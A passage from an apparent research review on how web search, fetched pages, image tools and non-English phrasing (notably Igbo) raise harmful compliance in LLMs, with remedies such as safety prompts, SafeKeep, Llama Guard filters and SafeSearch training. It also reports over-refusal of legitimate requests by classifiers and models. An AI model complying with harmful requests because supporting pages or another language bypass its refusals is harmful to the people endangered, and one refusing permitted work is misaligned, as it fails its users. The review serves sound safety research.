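| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |

All six models scored higher with opposing pages, but the rises for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude were very small. The average covers about 200 requests of four kinds, so a rise of 0.07 points could come from three or four answers changing from full refusal to full compliance. Only the two Gemini models' scores rose by about as much as those of the open-weight models, which rose by 0.45 on average.

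The first column leaves out requests for copyrighted text. On those requests, opposing pages lowered the scores of four models by 1.75 to 3.38 points, apparently because the models had often reproduced the text closed-book. If the categories are weighted by their number of requests, including copyright would make the average change negative for both Gemini models, Claude and DeepSeek. The exclusion is sensible for anyone concerned with dangerous requests, since a drop in copied text doesn't offset help with an attack, but the rise is not a general effect on everything these models should decline.

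Claude's commitment bias is surprisingly large given how little opposing pages affected its answers. The judge marked 11.7% of Claude's answers as harmful when Claude fetched the page for the request and 4.3% when it had fetched the page beforehand. However, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first column and 3.7 Sonnet for the second, and the second column includes copyright requests. The copyright requests might also explain part of DeepSeek's reversal, since its answers to them changed so much when it had a page.

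A page's effect on a model matters less if the model rarely fetches pages. In Nawal and colleagues' test with an optional fetch tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the tool for 26.7% of the harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3 for 18.2% and the two Gemini models for 8% to 10%. The Gemini models were the most affected by pages but among the least likely to fetch them unprompted.

### Low rates in English may not hold in other languages

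More recently, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that strongly enabled the harmful act. They also translated the requests into six other languages but kept the page, the system prompt and the tool schema in English.

The table gives the approximate percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer after a tool call, for six models and three of the languages.

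| Model | English | Chinese | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 21 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 45 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26 | 37 | 26 |

In English, the Claude models and Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rates. The two Claude models had similar overall rates, but Haiku fetched the page less often than Sonnet (21.3% of requests versus 49.2%) and answered harmfully more often when it did (44.4% versus 21.4%).

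Claude's advantage disappeared in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text on the web. Both Claude models fetched the page for more than three-quarters of the Igbo requests and then mostly gave harmful answers. Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason. Across all ten models, Igbo requests raised the calling rate by 27.5 points, and still raised it by 23.3 points when the researchers kept only translations that passed their strictest check for meaning and harmful intent.

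The Igbo figures for harm are less certain, because automated judges are less reliable in languages with little training text. When the researchers scored Igbo and Swahili answers directly and through two separate translations into English, all three labels agreed in only 60% to 86% of cases. The rise in Chinese is more certain, because GPT-4o's scores exactly matched a native speaker's 81% of the time in Chinese, close to the 85% in English.

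Like the researchers' other study of tool admission, this one has no answers without search for comparison, so its rates don't measure the effect of retrieval. But they show that a low rate in English is weak evidence of how a search agent will behave for users who write in another language.

### Frontier models with image tools

Takehi and colleagues tested the most recent commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out between February and April 2026. Their tests used image requests and image tools, not web search. The average failure rate of the eleven models in the main experiment rose by 5.7 percentage points, and each model's rise was larger than its margin of error.

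GPT-5.4 changed least, rising 2.3 points. The two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 4.3 to 4.7 points, Kimi-K2.6 by 10.4 and GLM-5V-Turbo by 12.6. The five commercial models rose by an average of 4.2 points and the six open-weight ones by 7.0. Weaker safety training in the open-weight models could explain this gap. But those models also failed more often without tools, and the study can't separate the effect of their training from that of their other differences.

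The three pairs of successive versions show that progress without tools does not always carry over.

| Earlier and later version | Change without tools | Change with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 to Kimi-K2.6 | −8.8 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.5 | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7 | +7.2 | +7.4 |

Moonshot AI appears to have made Kimi much safer in ordinary use, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the model had tools. Google's improvement held fully with tools. Claude Opus 4.7 failed more often than its predecessor, both with and without tools.

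The largest rise in failure rate, 15.2 points above the ordinary model, came from a separate test of Gemini 3 Flash with Agentic Vision, Google's built-in system for examining images with tools. This test is closer to what customers use than the researchers' own tool set-up, and its result counts against the idea that their set-up created the effect. But the researchers couldn't see or control Google's tools, so they can't say what caused the larger rise.

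These results are a poor guide to the size of any effect from web search. A zoom tool only gives the model another view of what the user supplied, while a search can return new text on the subject of the request. In the experiments with small open-weight models, that text caused most of the added harm. Search might affect frontier models more than image tools do, but it might also affect them less. Without tools, most of them failed on a fifth or more of the image requests, while Claude and GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to a far smaller share of An and colleagues' text questions.

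### Does the safest model stay the safest?

From their results with Wikipedia paragraphs, An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. A rank correlation can test how far this holds. It compares the order of the models in two conditions, and is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. With n models, and d the number of places each one moves,

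ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, for example, the squared changes in rank of the eight models add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/504 = 0.24. The table gives the correlations calculated from each study's published results.

| Study | Comparison | Models | Rank correlation | Safest without | Safest with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | 11 | 0.95 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
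| An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | 11 | 0.83 | Llama-2-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | 8 | 0.47 | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-mini |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | 8 | 0.24 | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b |
| Yu and colleagues | Wikipedia agent (SafeArena) | 5 | −0.70 | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o-mini |

When models differ widely in safety without documents or tools, their ranking stays much the same once they have them. In the two studies with high correlations, the share of unsafe answers or failures without documents or tools ranged from 0.3% to 38.5% in one and from 13.6% to 66.3% in the other. A model that starts out far worse than the others is likely to remain worse.

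The models' ranking by refusal rate carries over poorly when their initial rates are close. Seven of Rodríguez and colleagues' eight models refused between 89% and 100% of requests in conversation, but their refusal rates then ranged from 10% to 79%. Yu and colleagues' negative correlation is the least reliable because it covers only five models, whose refusal rates with the agent differed by at most 11 points, about the size of the margins of error.

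An and colleagues' own data show the same weakness among the best models. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions closed-book, so a developer could not have used that test to choose between them. With documents, the rate rose to about 9% for the two Llama models and 1% for Claude.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models closed-book and with the answer in the prompt. Phi-4 was the safest and Llama-3.1-8B the second safest in both tests, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from third closed-book to last with the answer in the prompt. A closed-book test is therefore useful for ruling out clearly unsafe models, but developers choosing among models that all refuse nearly everything need to test them with the documents or tools the models will have in use.

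### No direct test of web search on current models

None of these studies tests a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model on the same harmful requests with and without web search. All the figures come from outside researchers, so they don't show whether developers report such a test in their system cards, the safety documents they release with new models.

The closest comparisons each differ from that test in an important way. An and colleagues gave documents to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither model could search, and both are from 2024. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model also from 2024, with real web search. They also compared OpenAI's Operator with a model without tools, but the two differed in many features besides search. The Gemini 3 Flash test turned on a feature that Google sells, but that feature examines images.

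Search probably still makes some recent commercial models less safe, because related changes affected every such model that researchers tested. This evidence is indirect and doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. GPT-5.4 showed a small rise with image tools and Gemini 3 Flash showed a much larger one, which suggests that the effect of search will also differ considerably between developers.

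## What restores refusal, and at what cost?

Developers can restore much of the refusal that models lose when given search or tools. The largest gains came from separate safety checks and from training search agents on harmful requests. Averaged across models, written safety instructions recovered at most half of the loss. How much these remedies interfere with harmless use is harder to establish, because researchers often tested them only on harmful requests or on obviously harmless ones, and not on cases like a nurse asking about overdoses.

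### Safety instructions

The easiest option is to tell the model to be careful. Yu and colleagues gave their search agents two extra instructions. Before searching, the agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns, and then either make its query more neutral or explain why it couldn't proceed. After drafting an answer, it had to check the draft for accuracy, relevance and ethical problems. The table shows refusal rates in percent, averaged over five models. The rates with search are also averaged over three agents.

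| Requests | Closed-book | Search agents | Search agents with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97 | 80 | 86 |
| SafeArena | 84 | 61 | 73 |

The instructions recovered a little over a third of the lost refusals on XSTest and half on SafeArena. Refusal rose in 24 of 30 comparisons, but only one agent (Llama-3.2-3B with AutoGen, on SafeArena) returned to its closed-book rate. This partial recovery is a useful gain for two short instructions, although Yu and colleagues conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the decline.

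The effect varied a good deal between models. On XSTest with Wikipedia, Llama's refusal rate rose from 86% to 97%, one point below its closed-book rate, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 85% to 76%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's fall may be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. The average safety score of its answers rose slightly, from 4.76 to 4.84. The instruction to make queries more neutral may explain why it refused less often without its answers becoming less safe, since an agent can rewrite a harmful query and pass on harmless information instead of refusing.

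Yu and colleagues' test on harmless prompts used a web agent without the safety instructions, so it doesn't measure what the instructions cost.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues put a warning in the system prompt and another in the description of the page-fetching tool. Averaged over six models, the two warnings together lowered the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call from 57.4% to 43.2%. Hermes-3-8B improved most, from 78.7% to 42.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B called the tool slightly more often with the warnings.

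With both warnings, the models still called the tool for 6% (Mistral-7B) to 72% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B gives most of its harmful answers without calling the tool, so its low figure isn't reassuring. The researchers tried the warnings only on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the warnings also discourage legitimate searches.

A developer can also repeat the user's request just before the final answer, which cut refusal failures by 7.6% on average in Takehi and colleagues' image experiments.

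### Judging the request before the agent acts

Pan and colleagues found that the structured format of tool schemas weakens the internal signal for refusal. Their remedy, SafeKeep, removes the schemas from the prompt while the model decides whether a request is safe.

SafeKeep first gives the model the request, the agent's role and instructions, and plain-text descriptions of the tools. It prompts the model to act as a safety assessor and answer yes if carrying out the request would be unsafe, or no otherwise. If the model answers no, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its tool schemas unchanged. If it answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short apology, which the model continues as a refusal. The method needs no retraining or access to activations, so it also works with commercial models, but it adds a model call to every request.

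Pan and colleagues tested SafeKeep on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and 176 harmless ones that resemble them. As a control, they ran the same two-stage process but left the schemas in the safety check.

They report the refusal rate on harmful tasks and the overall accuracy, which counts a refused harmful task or a properly handled harmless one as correct. They don't report harmless tasks separately. But the two halves are equal in size, so

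accuracy = (refusal rate + harmless tasks handled correctly) / 2

and the missing figure is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate. For SafeKeep, the averages give 2 × 79.6 − 70.6 = 88.6%. The last three columns of the table use this calculation, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Refusal: no safeguard | Refusal: control | Refusal: SafeKeep | Harmless handled: no safeguard | Harmless handled: control | Harmless handled: SafeKeep |
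|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 94 | 57 | 87 |
| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 98 | 85 | 89 |

On average, adding a safety check raised refusal by 21 points, and describing the tools in plain text raised it by another 26. But the plain-text gain came mostly from the two small open-weight models. Plain text raised refusal by 9 points in Gemini 3.1 Flash and lowered it by 9 in GPT-5.4-mini.

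When the safety check used plain text instead of schemas, GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful tasks but handled about 87% of harmless ones correctly, compared with about 57% with schemas. Plain text therefore improved its judgement overall.

SafeKeep raised accuracy from 60.9% to 79.6%, which, as Pan and colleagues point out, it could not have done by refusing everything. But the share of harmless tasks handled properly fell by about 9 points. This loss matters more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than in a test that is half harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would mean about 200 additional mistakes on harmless requests for every additional harmful request refused. The real number is probably much lower, because most everyday requests don't resemble harmful ones as closely as AgentHarm's harmless tasks do.

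SafeKeep also made malicious instructions hidden in tool results succeed much less often. The tests used general agent tools, not web search specifically.

A separate classifier could also judge a request before the tool runs. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained one kind of classifier on the model's internal activations and another on the text of the request alone. Both almost perfectly separated harmful requests that had led to tool calls from neutral requests, so using the activations added little.

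The separation was misleadingly easy, because the neutral requests didn't mention the harmful subject. When the researchers tried protective and educational requests on the same subjects, the activation classifier wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of them. After the researchers included such requests in the training, both kinds of classifier caught more than 98% of the harmful calls and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. A language model had written the harmless requests and all the requests followed set patterns, so a classifier would probably do worse with real users. Even so, the test shows that a safeguard can look accurate and still block nearly everyone with a legitimate interest in a dangerous subject.

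### Filtering and shortening the retrieved pages

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to check 1,498 web pages before the model read them. It flagged 25.5% of the pages, including 18.8% of those opposing the harmful request and 39.4% of those enabling it. Most pages passed because they weren't harmful on their own.

Filtering out unsafe documents also did little to make answers safer in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. It lowered the unsafe-response rate of their Qwen2.5-7B agent, which they had trained for usefulness, from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set of requests and from 36.3% to 35.2% on the other. Blocking the agent's unsafe search queries worked only slightly better.

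Because the danger seems to come from the combination of request and page, Nawal and colleagues also had Llama Guard judge the two together. They used 577 pairs, each with a page that either strongly opposed or strongly enabled the request. They then replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page. The table shows the percentage of cases Llama Guard flagged.

| Request | Request alone | Page alone | Request and page together |
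|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97.1 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Neutral, with the same pages | 0.0 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary quiz question, with a harmless page | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Llama Guard caught 97.1% of the harmful requests when it checked them alone, but it often let them through when it also checked a web page that it classified as safe. For openly harmful requests like these, a developer would do better to check only the request.

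Nawal and colleagues treat the drop to 35.0% under the neutral instruction as a weakness, because risky pages get through when the request looks harmless. But summarising a page that warns against a crime is a legitimate task, so the joint check blocked some legitimate summaries when it flagged 27.4% of the pairs with opposing pages. It also missed 57.8% of the pairs with enabling pages. The perfect result on 488 quiz questions doesn't reveal this problem because those questions don't involve dangerous subjects.

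Many search systems shorten pages before the model reads them, which might also remove some of what weakens refusal. Nawal and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on six models:

- **Summarising:** GPT-4o replaced each page with a factual summary of 400 words. The share of harmful answers fell from 46.9% to 38.9%, compared with 22.2% closed-book.
- **Selecting passages:** BM25 picked the five passages that best matched the harmful request. The share of harmful answers hardly changed, at 45.4%.

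Summarising worked well only for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate fell slightly below its closed-book level. A good summary keeps the subject of the page, and a keyword search picks the passages closest to the request, so both keep the topical relevance that seems to weaken refusal.

Changing when the model fetches the page reduced harm by a similarly modest amount. Fetching it in an earlier turn had no apparent downside, and it raised seven models' average accuracy on 94 ordinary questions from 68.5% to 85.0%.

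### Filtering the answer

Filtering the finished answer removed far more harm. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the harmful request and the model's answer, and counted every flagged answer as a refusal. The table gives averages over eight models. The starting rates differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

| How the model received the page | Harmful answers before filtering (%) | Harmful answers after filtering (%) | False positives (%) |
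|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6 | 3.6 | 7–9 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9 | 5.0 | 14–18 |
| Fetched for the request | 46.4 | 5.1 | 21–25 |
| Fetched beforehand | 38.1 | 4.3 | 15–19 |

When models fetched the page for the request, the filter removed almost nine in ten of the harmful answers. It shrank the gap between answering with and without a page from 21.8 percentage points to 1.5. Both rates are low with the filter, so the 42% relative increase with a page that Nawal and colleagues stress amounts to 15 more harmful answers per 1,000 requests.

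All the answers in this test were to harmful requests, so the false-positive rate of 21% to 25% measures how often fairly mild answers to such requests were replaced with refusals, not harm to ordinary users. Some of those answers may have been harmful enough to refuse, since Llama Guard and GPT-4o often disagree about which answers are harmful. The rising rate suggests that answers based on pages about dangerous subjects are harder to classify. People with legitimate questions about those subjects might therefore lose useful answers, but measuring how many answers would require a test with harmless requests.

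### Training search agents to be safe

Instead of adding checks around a model, developers can train it to search and answer safely. Zhan and colleagues did this with SafeSearch, a method that mixes 79,168 ordinary quiz questions with 12,204 potentially harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for correct answers to the quiz questions. For the harmful instructions, a judge rates both the final answer and each search query. Leaving aside small penalties for badly formatted output, the reward is

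R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

F is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and a helpfulness score from 1 to 4 for a safe one, so explaining the law or suggesting a safe alternative can earn more than a bare refusal. Each v is the score for one query, +1 if safe and −3.5 if unsafe. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 after one safe query earns 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.505. An unsafe answer after one unsafe query earns 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035) ≈ −0.77.

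The table compares unsafe-response rates, in percent, for the two models that Zhan and colleagues trained.

| Requests | Model | Closed-book | Agent trained only for usefulness | Agent trained with SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.8 | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| Redteaming Resistance | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 63.5 | 15.0 |
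| StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 36.3 | 3.3 |

SafeSearch more than made up for the effect of search. In all four comparisons, the agent's unsafe-response rate was less than half that of the original model without search. Part of the gain came from searching less. When trained only for usefulness, the 7-billion-parameter agent searched for 72.8% of Redteaming Resistance requests and 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 21.8% and 4.9% after SafeSearch.

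The method barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. On three sets of quiz questions, the larger agent matched or slightly outperformed the one trained only for usefulness, and the smaller agent's scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

The researchers retrained the larger agent with parts of the reward removed to see what each part contributed. Without the scores for queries, its unsafe-response rates rose from 6.7% to 10.2% and from 3.3% to 9.5%, a surprisingly large effect for a term with a weight of only 0.01. Removing the helpfulness scores as well lowered the rates to 4.8% and 2.7%, but the average helpfulness of safe answers fell from 2.76 to 2.04 on one set and from 2.62 to 1.83 on the other. Rewarding safety alone therefore produced the fewest harmful answers, but mainly by encouraging unhelpful refusals.

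SafeSearch reports the best result for a search agent in these studies, but it used two small Qwen2.5 models that searched a stored copy of Wikipedia. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and scored the final results, so the agents may have learned, in part, to write answers that this model scores highly. Good accuracy on quiz questions is also weak evidence that the agents would still answer legitimate questions about drugs or weapons, because quiz questions rarely touch on dangerous subjects.

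### Whether refusals learned in text carry over to tools

SafeSearch trains the agent while it uses its search tool. A simpler approach is to train the model further to refuse in ordinary text, in the hope that it also makes fewer harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tried this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with normal answers, all without tools. The table shows how often the models then called the page-fetching tool, in percent.

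| Model | Harmful requests, before training | Harmful requests, after training | Harmless requests, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in the first three models, which kept using the tool for nearly all harmless requests. Training a model to refuse in text can therefore reduce harmful tool calls, even though the training includes no tools. But it impaired tool use in the other models. Llama-3.2-3B stopped using the tool for about a fifth of the harmless requests, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using it altogether, and Qwen began repeating the text that marks a tool call.

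The pilot used one training recipe and one run per model, so different settings might have avoided the failures. It also counted only tool calls, not harmful answers given without them. Nawal and colleagues suggest comparing this approach with training on the decision to call a tool, and with a combination of the two.

### Reducing needless refusals

Maskey and colleagues found that harmful passages can also make a model refuse harmless questions. To correct this, they changed the model's activations while it wrote its answer. They computed a steering direction, v, in much the same way as a refusal direction. It points from harmless questions that the model refused because of harmful passages towards harmless questions that it answered when given harmless passages.

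For each new piece of text that the model generates, they add a multiple of v to the activations in one middle layer:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. This needs no retraining but does require an open-weight model. Steering cut needless refusals from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen1.5-7B.

The method's effect on safety is unknown. Maskey and colleagues state that it preserves legitimate refusals, but they give no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering, even though their test set contains 232 such questions. This is concerning because the steering direction leads away from refusal and does not account for harmful questions. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that produced the most direct answers to harmless questions, and a model that answered everything would meet that criterion perfectly. They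 chose these settings using part of the test set, so the improvement may look somewhat larger than it would on new questions.

### Which remedies address the text and which address the tools

The remedies act on different causes, and researchers tested some of them only in settings without web search.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Setting of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions | The decision to search and the answer | Search agents and a page-fetching tool |
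| SafeKeep | The effect of tool schemas on the safety judgement | General agent tools |
| Page filter, summaries and selected passages | Retrieved text | Web pages and, for filtering, Wikipedia |
| Fetching the page beforehand | The tool setting | Web pages |
| Answer filter | Harmful answers from any cause | Web pages |
| SafeSearch | Search queries and answers | Wikipedia |
| Refusal training in text | The decision to call a tool | A page-fetching tool |
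| Steering against needless refusals | The effect of harmful passages on harmless questions | Retrieved passages |

When agents could only read pages, the retrieved text caused most of the added harm, yet remedies that acted on the text helped least. This is probably because the relevance that makes a page useful also weakens refusal, so developers can't remove the risk without making the search worse. They can avoid this problem by judging the request before the search or checking the answer afterwards.

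An agent that can send messages or move money needs a safety check before it acts, because a filter on its written answer may run only after the damage is done. SafeKeep is the most promising remedy here for such agents. It could also help with search, since the model judges safety before it reads any page.

SafeKeep and request filters are unlikely to help when the request looks harmless and the danger comes from the page. Llama Guard flagged none of the neutral requests on their own, even when the page they referred to strongly enabled harm. An answer filter might still catch a harmful reply, but Nawal and colleagues tested theirs only with openly harmful requests.
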